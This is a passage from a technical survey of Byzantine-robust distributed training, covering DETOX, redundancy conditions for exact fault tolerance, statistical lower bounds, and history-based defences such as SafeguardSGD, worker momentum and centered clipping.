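The drawback is that the server no longer recovers the correct gradient in every round. Gupta and Vaidya aim instead for convergence to the exact minimiser, and argue that gradient descent recovers from temporary damage because it converges from any starting point. That assumption is reasonable for convex losses but not for neural networks, where El Mhamdi and colleagues' brief early attack did lasting damage.

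With q = 0.1, a Byzantine worker gets an average of nine false gradients into the updates before the server catches it, however rarely it attacks. An unchecked update can be arbitrarily large, so even one may be enough to ruin the model. The proof shows that the server eventually identifies every Byzantine worker that keeps attacking with at least some fixed probability per round. In a finite run, an attacker can instead behave honestly until the last round, then send a false gradient with a 90% chance of going unchecked.

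A refinement of the scheme makes this worse by lowering the probability of a check as the loss falls, so checks become rare near the end of training. If f = 2 and attackers are assumed to tamper in every round, the formula gives a probability of 93% when the loss is 2.3 but only 14% when it is 0.1. The server could simply always check the last rounds, which would add little computation to a long run.

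### Voting first, then aggregating robustly

*DETOX* (Rajput, Charles and colleagues, 2019) combines a small amount of replication with the robust rules of earlier sections. The server divides the workers at random into groups of r, where r is smaller than 2f + 1, and takes a vote in each. Attackers may win the vote in a few groups, so the server combines the winning vectors robustly instead of adding them up. For example, it can average them in small batches and take the median of the averages.

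Random grouping works well because attackers need a majority in a group to have any effect, and the chance that they get one falls exponentially as the groups grow. The theorem requires r to be at least 3 + 2 log₂ f, and its proof assumes that at most one worker in 80 is Byzantine. With 8,000 workers and f = 100, 17 copies are enough, whereas DRACO needs 201. With 99% probability, attackers then win the vote in at most 14 of about 470 groups.

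The resulting aggregate is not exact. With high probability, its distance from the true gradient is of order s/√b, ignoring logarithmic factors, where s² is the noise in a single example's gradient and b is the batch size. This is about the same as the sampling error of an ordinary batch without attackers, and it hardly depends on the number of Byzantine workers. But because the error depends on the gradient noise, convergence theorems for attack-free training no longer carry over automatically.

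Rajput and colleagues tested DETOX with 45 workers, five of them Byzantine, in groups of three. This setup is far outside the range of the theorem, but the attackers can win at most two of the 15 votes, and they win none in about 60% of random groupings. They used the "a little is enough" attack, in which they estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest gradients and send the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The table gives the accuracy on test images.

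| Rule | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, with DETOX | CIFAR-100, alone | CIFAR-100, with DETOX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 43.7% | 86.2% | 8.6% | 59.5% |
| MultiKrum | 45.2% | 80.3% | 17.2% | 43.0% |
| Bulyan | 42.6% | 76.8% | 11.1% | 46.8% |

Voting probably accounts for only part of the improvement. With DETOX, each worker averaged 96 gradients per round instead of 32, which reduced the noise in the honest vectors that this attack exploits. The server also had less work, with 15 vectors to aggregate instead of 45. Under a weaker attack that reversed gradients, where all the rules did well, the median reached 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 five times as fast with DETOX as without it.

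The guarantee also depends on the attacker being unable to choose which workers to corrupt after learning the groups, which stay the same throughout training. Otherwise, it could corrupt two workers in each of eight groups and control a majority of the 15 votes with only 16 of the 45 workers.

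## Guarantees about the final model: redundant objectives and statistical error

DRACO recovers the correct gradient in every round because several workers compute each gradient. A server can also find exactly the right model without recovering any individual gradient, provided the honest workers' losses are all minimized at the same point.

Gupta and Vaidya (2020), in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, show when exact fault tolerance is possible. An algorithm has exact fault tolerance if its output minimises the honest workers' total loss even when up to f of the n workers are Byzantine. For convex, differentiable losses, the server can achieve this if and only if the losses satisfy 2f-redundancy, which means that the total loss of any n − 2f honest workers has the same minimisers as the total loss of all the honest workers.

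### Five measurements of a point

Suppose five workers each make one noiseless measurement that depends on an unknown point (u, v) in the plane. The true point is (2, 1). At most one worker is Byzantine, so n − 2f = 3.

| Worker | Quantity measured | Report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | u | 2 |
| 2 | v | 1 |
| 3 | u + v | 3 |
| 4 | u − v | 1 |
| 5 (Byzantine) | u + 2v | 7 instead of 4 |

A worker's loss at a candidate point is the squared difference between its measurement and the value that point would give. Any three of these measurements determine the point (2, 1), so it is the only joint minimiser of any three honest losses, and 2f-redundancy holds.

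The server looks for a point that fits four of the five reports, and (2, 1) fits the first four. No other point can fit four reports, because at least three of them would be honest, and only (2, 1) fits three honest reports. Gradient descent with plain averaging would instead converge to (2.375, 1.75), the least-squares solution for all five reports.

The server never recovers what worker 5 really measured. A vote on gradients would not have helped either. At (0, 0), for example, the honest gradients are (−4, 0), (0, −2), (−6, −6) and (−2, 2), and no two match.

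The server may be unable to identify the point even if every four measurements determine it. Suppose workers 1, 2 and 3 report u = 2, worker 4 reports v = 1, and worker 5 reports v = 3. Then (2, 1) and (2, 3) each fit four reports, and the server can't tell whether worker 4 or worker 5 is lying.

### Why the condition is necessary and sufficient

The same ambiguity arises whenever 2f-redundancy fails. Divide the workers into a group A of n − 2f workers and two groups B and C of f workers each. Suppose A's total loss has a minimiser q that does not minimise the total loss of A and B together. Let the workers in C report losses whose only minimum is at q. If C is Byzantine, the server must return a minimiser for A and B, so it cannot return q. If B is Byzantine, the server must return q, the only minimiser for A and C. The server receives the same n losses in both cases, so its answer is wrong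 in at least one case.

This argument applies only if the server cannot rule out either case in advance. In DRACO it can, because it knows which workers hold the same examples, so it can minimise the loss on the whole batch even if different groups of workers have different minimisers.

To prove that 2f-redundancy is sufficient, Gupta and Vaidya have every worker send its entire loss function to the server, which searches for a group of n − f workers and a point that minimises the total loss of every n − 2f members of that group. Any n − f honest workers form such a group, so the search succeeds. The group it finds contains at least n − 2f honest workers, so the point minimises their total loss and, by 2f-redundancy, the total loss of all honest workers. This half of the proof does not need convexity.

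The search is practical only for small systems. With 25 workers and f = 5, there are 53,130 groups of 20, each with 15,504 subgroups of 15. For non-negative losses, Gupta and Vaidya also give a method that requires less computation and does not examine subgroups. The server subtracts each loss's minimum from that loss, then picks the n − f workers whose total adjusted loss can be made smallest.

Without redundancy, the method that needs less computation still guarantees that its output's total loss over some group of honest workers, missing at most f of them, is no higher than the minimum total loss over all honest workers. But with 20 honest workers and f = 5, the model could be useless for a quarter of them.

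For convex losses, 2f-redundancy is a strong condition. Let x* minimise the honest total, and take two groups of n − 2f honest workers that differ only in that one contains worker i and the other worker j. Since x* minimises both groups' totals, both sums of gradients are zero there, so ∇Qᵢ(x*) = ∇Qⱼ(x*). All honest gradients at x* are therefore equal, and since they sum to zero, each is zero. This means x* also minimises every honest worker's own loss, though that loss may have other minimisers from which the worker could not distinguish x* by itself. Krum's convergence theorem similarly requires the noise to vanish at stationary points.

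### Approximate redundancy

A little noise in the five measurements would violate 2f-redundancy, because no point would fit four reports exactly. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, therefore allow an error. An algorithm is (f, ε)-resilient if, for every group of n − f honest workers, its output lies within ε of a minimiser of their total loss. The losses have (2f, ε)-redundancy if removing up to f workers from any group of n − f moves the minimisers by at most ε.

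They measure distance between parameters because multiplying every loss by a thousand changes the losses and gradients but not the minimiser. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* also uses the name (f, ε)-resilience, but for a bound of ε on the expected squared gradient norm.

No deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error of at most ε unless the losses have (2f, ε)-redundancy. If they do, the server can achieve an error of at most 2ε. For each group of n − f workers, it finds a minimiser and measures its distance from the minimisers of the group's subgroups of n − 2f. It then picks the group whose largest distance is smallest. The largest distance is at most ε for an honest group, so it is also at most ε for the chosen group. The chosen group shares at least n − 2f workers with any honest group of n − f, so both groups' minimisers are within ε of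 the shared workers' minimiser and therefore within 2ε of each other.

An attacker can push the error almost to 2ε. Suppose three workers train a single parameter x, and the two honest workers have losses x² and (x − 2)². The sum of these losses is smallest at x = 1, and each loss alone is smallest at a point 1 away from that, so ε = 1. The Byzantine worker reports the loss (x − 3.9)². Because 2 and 3.9 are closer together than 0 and 2, the server returns their midpoint, 2.95, which is 1.95 away from the correct answer.

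### What gradient filters achieve

In practice, workers send gradients rather than whole loss functions. Liu and colleagues analyse two aggregation rules for this case, assuming each honest worker sends the exact gradient of its own loss.

With comparative gradient elimination, the server drops the f longest gradients and adds up the rest. If a Byzantine vector survives, the server must have dropped an honest one that was at least as long. When the honest workers share a minimiser, their gradients all shrink to zero near it, so any Byzantine vector that survives must shrink too.

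The theorem assumes that each honest loss is L-smooth and that the average of any n − f honest losses is μ-strongly convex. If f/n is below μ/(μ + 2L), the parameters converge to within

4Lf / (μ − (f/n)(μ + 2L)) · ε

of the honest minimiser. Since μ can't exceed L, the rule tolerates fewer than a third Byzantine workers even in the best case. With 25 workers and L = 2μ, the bound is about 27ε for f = 2 and 160ε for f = 4, and there is no guarantee for f = 5. The exhaustive search guarantees 2ε in all these cases.

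For the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, the theorem requires any two honest gradients to differ by at most λ times the length of the longer one, at every point, with λ < μ/(L√d). This condition rules out approximate redundancy, because it forces all honest gradients to be zero at the honest minimiser, as in the exact case. The h honest gradients sum to zero there, so if the longest had length M > 0, the sum of its differences from the others would have length hM. But the condition limits that length to (h − 1)λM, which is smaller.

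In a small experiment, both rules did better than the theorems would suggest. Six workers made noisy measurements of a point in the plane, with ε = 0.089. When one worker reversed its gradient, the result was 0.024 from the honest minimiser with gradient elimination and 0.017 with the trimmed mean. Neither theorem covers this case. With the reported L = 2 and μ = 0.712, the theorem for gradient elimination requires f/n below 0.151, but here f/n is 1/6, or about 0.167. The theorem for the trimmed mean requires λ below 0.25, but λ is at least 1 whenever some point fits one honest measurement and not another.

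*Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy* (2020) proves exact fault tolerance for a system with no server, under 2f-redundancy and a further condition on the losses. *Byzantine fault-tolerant distributed set intersection with redundancy* (2024) considers more general networks.

### Data from one distribution

If all workers minimised the expected loss over the same distribution, their losses would be identical and 2f-redundancy would hold. But each worker has only a sample of m examples, so its minimiser differs from that of the expected loss by a random amount, and the redundancy is only approximate.

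To illustrate the size of ε, suppose the workers are estimating the mean of a normal population with standard deviation s. Each honest worker's minimiser is the average of its m examples, which has standard deviation s/√m. The difference between the average over n − f honest workers and the average after removing the f with the highest values gives an estimate of ε. With n = 25, this difference is typically about 0.16s/√m for f = 2 and 1.27s/√m for f = 11. When f/n is small, it is roughly (f/n) · s/√m, up to a logarithmic factor.

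The honest minimiser also differs from the population mean, by about s/√(hm), or 0.21s/√m for f = 2, because the sample is finite. The final error therefore has one part proportional to (f/n)/√m from the attackers and another proportional to 1/√(nm) from sampling.

Yin and colleagues prove that both are unavoidable. For a normal distribution in d dimensions with fixed variance, any algorithm has a constant probability of an error of at least order

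(f/n)/√m + √(d/(nm)),

however much the workers communicate. To simplify the proof, they let each worker be Byzantine independently with probability f/n.

The attackers' term comes from another pair of cases that the server can't tell apart, in which the populations have means −δ/2 and δ/2. If δ is small, the workers' averages have nearly the same distribution in both cases, and the attackers can send values that make up the difference. With f/n = 2/25, they can do so for δ/2 up to about 0.11s/√m. The server then receives messages with the same distribution in both cases, so in at least one of them its error is 0.11s/√m or more with probability at least one half.

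Measured in an honest worker's standard deviations, this limit equals the one for two of 25 workers to reverse the median in the attack from *Fall of Empires*. That attack therefore exploited an ambiguity in the data that no aggregation rule can resolve.

### Error rates of practical methods

Chen, Su and Xu divide the workers into groups, average the gradients in each group and take the geometric median of the averages. Clean groups must outnumber those containing an attacker, so the method needs more than 2f groups. With 25 workers and f = 2, five groups of five are enough. A larger f requires smaller groups, whose averages are noisier, so the error grows with √(f/n) instead of f/n.

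Yin and colleagues improve this dependence with the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean. The trimmed mean requires light-tailed gradients and a trimming fraction β of at least f/n, and the attackers' term in its bound is proportional to β. The median needs only bounded variance and skewness, but its bound has an extra term of order 1/m because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. Averaging m examples reduces both the spread and the skewness by a factor of √m, so this difference falls as 1/m, but adding workers does not reduce it.

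Ignoring constants, with one parameter, 100 workers, f = 10 and 10,000 examples per worker, the attackers' term is 0.0032s for the geometric median method and 0.001s for the other two. The sampling term is also 0.001s. More generally, attackers do not change the order of the best possible error when f is at most about √n.

Adding more workers does not reduce the attackers' term if the share of Byzantine workers stays the same. If 10% of phones are Byzantine and each phone holds 100 examples, the term is 0.01s whether there are a thousand phones or a billion.

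The bounds look much worse for models with many parameters. The table takes its rates from Chen, Su and Xu and from Yin and colleagues, and the dependence on the number of parameters, d, from *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018). It omits constants and logarithms.

| Method | Attackers' term | Sampling term | Extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median of group averages | √(f/n) · √(d/m) | √(d/(nm)) | – |
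| Coordinate-wise median | (f/n) · √(d/m) | d/√(nm) | √d/m |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean, β = f/n | (f/n) · d/√m | d/√(nm) | – |
| Lower bound | (f/n)/√m | √(d/(nm)) | – |

Yin and colleagues call their rates order-optimal, but only when the number of parameters, d, is held fixed. With a million parameters, the error term due to the attackers exceeds the lower bound by a factor of a thousand for the median and a million for the trimmed mean. The theorem for the median also requires the number of workers to exceed about 4d times a logarithmic factor.

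The experiments were far outside this range. They trained a logistic regression to recognise handwritten digits with 40 workers, two of which had wrong labels. The model has 7,850 parameters, so the theorem would require more than 31,000 workers. Accuracy was still 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean. Averaging reached 76.8% under attack and 88.0% without an attack.

### What convexity adds

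Chen, Su and Xu assume that the population loss is strongly convex, and so do Yin and colleagues in their main results. Write Δ for the largest distance between the aggregate and the population gradient at any x. The bound has to cover all x at once because the workers reuse the same data in every round, so the parameters come to depend on the data. With step size 1/L, Yin and colleagues show that

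‖x_T − x*‖ ≤ (1 − μ/(L + μ))ᵀ ‖x₀ − x*‖ + 2Δ/μ.

The first term soon becomes negligible, leaving an error proportional to Δ. For convex losses that are not strongly convex, they bound only the excess loss, because a small gradient error can move the minimiser a long way. For non-convex losses, they show that the gradient norm falls to √2 · Δ in at least one round, which is the usual kind of error floor. The lower bound matches their rates only in the strongly convex case.

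For quadratic losses, a single round of communication is enough to achieve an error with the same dependence on f/n, n and m as that of gradient descent with the median. Each worker minimises its own loss and sends the resulting parameters to the server, which takes their coordinate-wise median.

### Later improvements

Data and Diggavi (2020) report in *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data* that Su and Xu used a filter from high-dimensional statistics to reduce the squared error to order d/(nm) when a constant share of workers are attackers. This rate leaves out the attackers' term, which is at least (f/n)²/m by the lower bound. The omission matters little for large models. With 10% Byzantine workers and a million parameters, (f/n)²/m is smaller than d/(nm) until there are about 100 million workers. A bigger obstacle is that the method needs on the order of d²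 examples, or a trillion for a million parameters.

*Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* addresses a weakness of the non-convex guarantee, that attackers may trap training at a saddle point. According to Data and Diggavi, it achieves the same rate with the same filter and also guarantees that training escapes saddle points. Their own analysis allows workers' data distributions to differ and up to a quarter of workers to be Byzantine. Its squared error is of order d/m plus a term for those differences, so the error does not fall as more workers join.

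The dependence on d can be much weaker if only a few parameters matter. Wang, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited*, study linear models in which at most k of the d parameters are non-zero. One machine, which has to be trustworthy, takes the trimmed mean of the workers' gradients. It uses the result to correct the loss on its own data, and minimises that loss with a penalty that pushes most parameters to zero. After enough rounds, the error is of order

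√(k log d/(nm)) + β√(k log d/m).

With a million parameters, ten of them non-zero, √(k log d) is about 12, whereas √d is 1,000. But the method needs a good sparse model to start from, and each round multiplies the remaining error by roughly k log d/√m, so, ignoring constants, the error shrinks only if each worker has more than 19,000 examples. Using the median instead of the trimmed mean reduces this to about 140. Wang and colleagues also point out that the share of Byzantine workers is usually unknown, which makes it hard to choose β.

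They extend the method to support vector machines, which sort examples into two classes. Their theorem for a single round includes the attackers' term, but they claim that several rounds achieve the same rate as pooling all the data on one machine. This can't be right with a fixed share of Byzantine workers and enough workers, because the attackers can still make two slightly different populations look the same to the server, and further rounds over the same data don't distinguish them.

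## Using past gradients to remove the noise floor

The attackers' term in Yin and colleagues' lower bound, (f/n)/√m, shrinks as each worker's sample size m grows. In stochastic gradient descent, workers draw new examples every round, so a server that used all of them could limit the attackers' influence more tightly as training went on. A memoryless rule loses this advantage because it uses only the current round's vectors.

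Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that if workers' gradient noise is independent, every permutation-invariant method has an error floor proportional to (f/n)σ², even if all honest workers draw from the same distribution and the loss is strongly convex. A method is permutation-invariant if its output stays the same when someone shuffles the workers' names separately in each round. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan all have this property and use no history. DRACO uses no history either, but the theorem does not apply to it because honest copies of a gradient have the same noise and the server knows which workers computed them.

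### Two cases that look the same in every round

The proof compares two cases. For example, suppose there are 600 workers, of which 60 may be Byzantine, and a single parameter x.

- Every worker is honest. A worker's gradient is x − 7.75 with probability 1/60 and x otherwise. The true gradient is therefore x − 0.129, the noise variance is just under 1, and the best x is 0.129.
- The loss is ½x², so the best x is 0, and honest workers always send exactly x. In each round the attackers draw a random number, with the same distribution as the number of x − 7.75 messages in the all-honest case. That many of them send x − 7.75, and the rest send x.

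In either case, about ten of the 600 messages are x − 7.75, and the server can't tell whether they come from rare examples or attackers. The median ignores them and leads to 0, which is wrong if everyone is honest, while the average includes them and leads to 0.129, which is wrong if attackers sent them.

In general, the large error has probability f/(6n). If f is at least 4(1 + ln T), there is at least a 50% chance that none of the T rounds has more than f large errors, so the attackers can imitate all of them. For f = 60, this condition holds for more than a million rounds. The condition is stricter than necessary. With 25 workers and f = 11, it holds for only five rounds, but an exact calculation gives a 95% chance that the imitation works for a million rounds.

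The two minimisers are σ√(f/(6n))/μ apart, where μ is the strong convexity constant, and no output can be close to both. So in at least one case, the expected excess loss is at least (f/n)σ²/(96μ) and the expected squared gradient norm is at least (f/n)σ²/48. Larger batches lower this floor by reducing σ², but running more rounds does not lower it.

A server that records which worker sent each gradient can easily tell the two cases apart. Over 600 rounds, each worker in the all-honest case sends x − 7.75 about ten times, whereas in the other case 60 workers send it about 100 times each and the remaining 540 never send it.

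This works only if the attackers stay on the same machines. Chen, Su and Xu allow an attacker to take over different machines in each round, which would spread the false messages evenly over all 600 workers. The lower bound then applies to every method, even those that use past gradients. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance so that an attacker cannot pose as someone else.

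### How small biases add up

Experiments had already shown that biases hidden in the noise do real damage. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) introduced the attack that DETOX later faced, in which the Byzantine workers repeat a small shift every round, keeping it within the normal scatter of honest vectors. They do not need to see the honest vectors, because they can estimate the scatter well enough from their own data.

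On CIFAR-10, with 20% of the workers corrupt, the attack cut the model's accuracy by 66% with Krum, 52% with Bulyan and 45% with a form of trimmed mean. These losses are relative to an accuracy of 59.6% without an attack. Even with 5% corrupt, the loss with Krum was 33%. Plain averaging did best, with a loss of 28%, because it dilutes the shift with the honest majority's vectors, whereas Krum may return the shifted vector. Averaging is still not a defence, because a single worker can control the average by sending one large vector.

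Such a bias becomes visible only over time. Suppose a false vector is the true gradient plus a fixed shift of length 0.3σ. A typical honest vector is about σ away from the true gradient, so in any one round the false vector looks more accurate than the honest ones.

Suppose the server adds up each worker's vectors over T rounds. All workers compute their gradients at the same parameters, so the honest sums differ only in their noise. The variances of independent errors add up to Tσ², so a typical honest sum is √T · σ from the sum of the true gradients. The false sum, biased by 0.3σ per round, is 0.3Tσ away. The two distances are equal after about 11 rounds, and after 100 rounds they are 10σ and 30σ. In general, a constant bias of length b exceeds the noise after roughly (σ/b)² rounds, so the largest constant bias that can stay hidden for T rounds is of order σ/√T.

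### Accumulated tests for convex losses

Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018), in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use such sums to expel attackers. Their server keeps two running totals for each worker i:

Bᵢ = Σₜ gᵢ,ₜ and Aᵢ = Σₜ ⟨gᵢ,ₜ, xₜ − x₁⟩.

In every round, the algorithm compares the total of each worker's gradients with a median over the workers and permanently excludes any worker whose total is too far from that median. The distance thresholds are proportional to √T. The algorithm also excludes workers that send an obvious outlier in a single round, then takes a step using the remaining workers' gradients.

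The second total, A, measures harm that the plain sum B can miss. For a convex loss with minimiser x*, the excess loss Q(xₜ) − Q(x*) is at most ⟨∇Q(xₜ), xₜ − x*⟩. If a worker adds an error eₜ to the true gradient in round t, the harm it can do over the run is governed by

Σₜ ⟨eₜ, xₜ − x*⟩ = Σₜ ⟨eₜ, xₜ − x₁⟩ + ⟨Σₜ eₜ, x₁ − x*⟩.

The server can't compute the left-hand side, because it doesn't know x*. But the first term on the right is the worker's deviation in A, and the second is at most its deviation in B times the distance from x₁ to x*. An attacker that survives both tests can therefore do harm of order √T in total, or 1/√T per round.

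The theorem assumes that the loss is convex and L-smooth, that the search covers only points within a known distance D of x₁, and that no honest gradient is ever more than V away from the true one. For any f below n/2, the excess loss at the average of the parameters is then, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, of order

LD²/T + DV/√(nT) + (f/n) · DV/√T.

The first two terms are the same as in ordinary training. The attackers add the third, and Alistarh and colleagues prove that no method can avoid it. With 25 workers, the third term is 0.4 times the second for f = 2 and 2.2 times for f = 11. All three terms go to zero as T grows, and none depends explicitly on the number of parameters.

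The bound V on the noise is a strong assumption, which even normally distributed noise violates. If an honest worker's errors are sometimes much larger than V, the server may permanently expel that worker.

### SafeguardSGD and non-convex losses

The tests for convex losses do not carry over to neural networks. In *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) tried them on an image classifier. A simple attack made the server expel most of the honest workers, or made training diverge or settle at a very poor model.

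SafeguardSGD keeps only the sum of each worker's gradients and restarts it at regular intervals. The errors eₜ in a window of rounds harm progress through the sum of ⟨∇Q(xₜ), eₜ⟩, by the descent inequality. If the true gradient ∇Q hardly changed within the window, this sum would be about ⟨∇Q, Σₜ eₜ⟩, which is small for any worker whose total stays near the others'. A window of about 1/γ rounds, where γ is the step size, is short enough for the proof to control the change in the gradient.

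With the smoothness and noise constants set to 1, SafeguardSGD needs about

(f²/n² + 1/n) · (Q(x₀) − Q*)/ε⁴

rounds, up to logarithmic factors, for the gradient norm to be at most ε in a constant share of them. There is no error floor, since ε can be as small as the user likes. Like the convex method, it tolerates any f below n/2 and assumes bounded noise, or noise whose large values are about as rare as those of a normal distribution.

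SafeguardSGD can also escape saddle points, which *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* describes as much harder when some workers are Byzantine. To do this, the server adds a little random noise to each step and keeps another set of sums over a longer window, because leaving a saddle point takes more rounds than reducing a large gradient. The method reaches points where the gradient norm is at most ε and no direction has curvature below −√ε. The bound on the number of rounds grows by a factor of d, the number of parameters, but the best known bound for attack-free training under the same assumptions also has this factor.

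Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, four of them Byzantine. They also tested Krum with three Byzantine workers, the most it permits, and the table reports Krum's results from that test. Training on the honest gradients alone reached 91.7% accuracy.

| Attack | Coordinate-wise median | Krum | Zeno | SafeguardSGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
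| Small repeated bias | 21.4% | 22.4% | 33.4% | 91.8% |
| Reversed gradient | 22.0% | 70.9% | 22.4% | 92.1% |
| Reversed gradient × 0.6 | 21.4% | 28.7% | 74.5% | 89.3% |
| Reversed gradient × 0.7 | 21.6% | 24.5% | 33.4% | 92.1% |

Allen-Zhu and colleagues designed the two scaled reversals to do the most damage to SafeguardSGD. At a scale of 0.6, the attackers stayed just below the thresholds and lowered the model's accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. At 0.7, the server began to catch some of them, and the damage disappeared. On CIFAR-100, a harder task, the undetected version reduced accuracy to 60%, compared with about 68% under the first two attacks in the table. So an attacker that knows the thresholds can still do some harm in a run of finite length.

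The experimenters set those thresholds by first running the task on a worker they knew to be honest. A server with no such worker and no trustworthy data of its own would have to guess the thresholds.

SafeguardSGD is less strict than the convex method about attackers staying on the same machines. If the server readmits all workers at the end of each long window, the theory requires this only within a window, and a machine that failed for a while can return to work. This variant still performed well against the small repeated bias.

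### Worker momentum and clipping

Workers can also do the averaging themselves and send the result. With momentum coefficient β, between 0 and 1, honest worker i sends

mᵢ,ₜ = (1 − β)gᵢ,ₜ + βmᵢ,ₜ₋₁

instead of its latest gradient. A gradient from k rounds ago has weight (1 − β)βᵏ in this average. After many rounds, the variance of the noise is close to

σ²(1 − β)²(1 + β² + β⁴ + …) = σ² · (1 − β)/(1 + β),

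which is σ²/19 for β = 0.9 and σ²/199 for β = 0.99. A constant bias keeps its full size because the weights add up to one. A bias of 0.3σ, well inside the scatter of the raw gradients, is therefore larger than the typical honest error of 0.23σ at β = 0.9, and over four times the error of 0.07σ at β = 0.99. The server can apply a robust rule to the momentum vectors without expelling anyone.

Karimireddy and colleagues recommend a rule called centered clipping. The server starts from a reference point v, normally the last round's aggregate, and shortens each worker's deviation from v to length τ if it is longer:

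R = v + (1/n) Σᵢ (mᵢ − v) · min{1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖}.

Together, the f attackers can move the result by at most fτ/n. In the five-worker example, take v = (1, 2) and τ = 0.5. All four honest vectors are within 0.5 of v, so the rule leaves them unchanged. It reduces the distance of the attacker's vector, (−9, −18), from v from 22.4 to 0.5. The result is (0.96, 1.91), close to the honest mean of (1, 2).

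Even without attackers, skewed gradients also bias median-like rules more than they bias clipping. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 16 honest workers, on data in which each class was half as common as the one before. With one image per worker in each round, models trained with the median, the geometric median or Krum learned only the two most common digits and reached about 75% accuracy. Models trained with clipping or the trimmed mean were not limited in this way.

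The convergence theorem applies to any rule whose expected squared distance from the honest mean is at most c(f/n)ρ², where c is a constant and ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest vectors. It requires only smoothness and bounded gradient variance. The average squared gradient norm over T rounds is then of order

√((σ²/T) · (1/n + f/n)),

ignoring constants, and this goes to zero. To achieve it, 1 − β has to shrink in proportion to 1/√T, so that the workers average over ever longer periods and leave the attackers ever less noise to hide in. The step size has to shrink at the same rate, or the old gradients in the average would come from parameters too far away to be useful. At a fixed β of 0.9, the attackers' room to hide shrinks to a nineteenth in terms of variance, but does not disappear.

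Karimireddy and colleagues prove the condition for centered clipping with poor constants, c = 4,000 and f ≤ n/10. With 25 workers and f = 2, the leading term of the bound is about 89 times what it would be without attackers, and bringing it back down to that level takes about 8,000 times as many rounds. They say they did not try to optimise these constants, and the method did far better in tests. On CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, 5 or 11 of them Byzantine, clipping with momentum came close to training without attackers under both the small repeated bias and the reversal attack from *Fall of Empires*. Momentum also helped most of the other rules.

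*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* extends the guarantee to any f below n/2. It requires the distance between the rule's output and the mean of the honest vectors to be at most a fixed multiple of the largest distance between any two honest vectors. The geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and a variant of Krum all meet this condition. With momentum, this variant of Krum converges without the original theorem's assumption that the noise vanishes at stationary points. The extension leaves out centered clipping, partly because the server would need to know σ to choose τ. In experiments on three image datasets, combining momentum with a robust rule worked best, and each alone did badly against some attacks.

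Which approach has the better bound depends on the noise. For a given accuracy, the attackers add a number of rounds proportional to (f/n)²V² with the accumulated tests and (f/n)σ² with momentum, again ignoring constants. If 10% of the workers are Byzantine and V is close to σ, they add about a tenth as many rounds with the tests as with momentum. But in the 600-worker example, where rare errors are about 7.6 times as large as σ, they add nearly six times as many with the tests.

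### Variance reduction and compression

Momentum makes the gradients less noisy but also out of date. A variant called momentum-based variance reduction corrects for this. Each worker computes the gradient of the same example z at both the current and the previous parameters:

mₜ = g(xₜ; z) + β(mₜ₋₁ − g(xₜ₋₁; z)).

If the loss on an example is ½(x − z)², the two gradients differ by exactly xₜ − xₜ₋₁, whatever z is. The correction therefore updates the old average without adding noise. For other losses the correction is only approximate, but the error is small when the steps are small.

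Karimireddy and colleagues show that, with this correction, the average squared gradient norm falls as T^(−2/3) instead of T^(−1/2). Reducing the gradient norm to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many rounds instead of 10,000, but the correction requires workers to compute two gradients per round.

Li, Liu and Yi (2026), in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication*, combine momentum with compression, which matters when sending a billion numbers takes longer than computing them. In Byz-VR-MARINA, an older method with compression, workers occasionally have to compute a gradient over their whole dataset and send it uncompressed. Li and colleagues' method does not need these full gradients. It extends Byz-EF21-SGDM, which already combined momentum with compression, by adding a second round of averaging:

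1. Each worker updates its momentum v as before, then a second average u ← (1 − η)u + ηv, where η = 1 − β.
2. The server and the worker both keep a copy of the worker's last estimate. The worker sends only the largest entries of the difference between u and this copy.
3. Both add these entries to their copies, so later messages can make up for whatever the worker left out.
4. The server applies a robust rule to its copies.

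For small η, the second average has about half the noise variance of the first. A single average with half the η would reduce the variance as much without using older gradients on average. The second average helps with compression, because a new gradient enters v with weight η but u with weight only η². For η = 0.1, these weights are 10% and 1%, so the compressed message contains much less fresh noise.

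The method takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds to reach a gradient norm of ε, or 1/ε³ with variance reduction. The variance-reduced version also requires each example's gradient to change smoothly with the parameters. Both versions work for any f below n/2 with a suitable rule, and neither needs large batches. The method assumes attackers stay on the same machines, since the server's copies would otherwise mix honest and false updates. If honest workers hold different kinds of data, an error floor remains that averaging over time cannot remove.

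### Finding attackers in a network without a server

Decentralised training has no server, and each machine averages its parameters with its neighbours'. In *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) aim to find the Byzantine machines and cut them off, so that the rest of the run needs no robust rule. Training starts with an existing robust method, which brings the honest machines close to agreement. Each machine then tests its neighbours once, ignores those that fail, and continues with ordinary averaging over the remaining links.

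For the test, each machine sets some data aside, splits it into two halves and sends its neighbours a gradient for each half. The sampling errors in an honest machine's two gradients are independent, whereas a machine with data from another distribution tends to deviate in the same direction in both. The test's cut-off limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of honest machines among those that fail the test. The test works even when the distribution of the gradients is unknown, which is useful because standard outlier tests become unreliable when there are many parameters.

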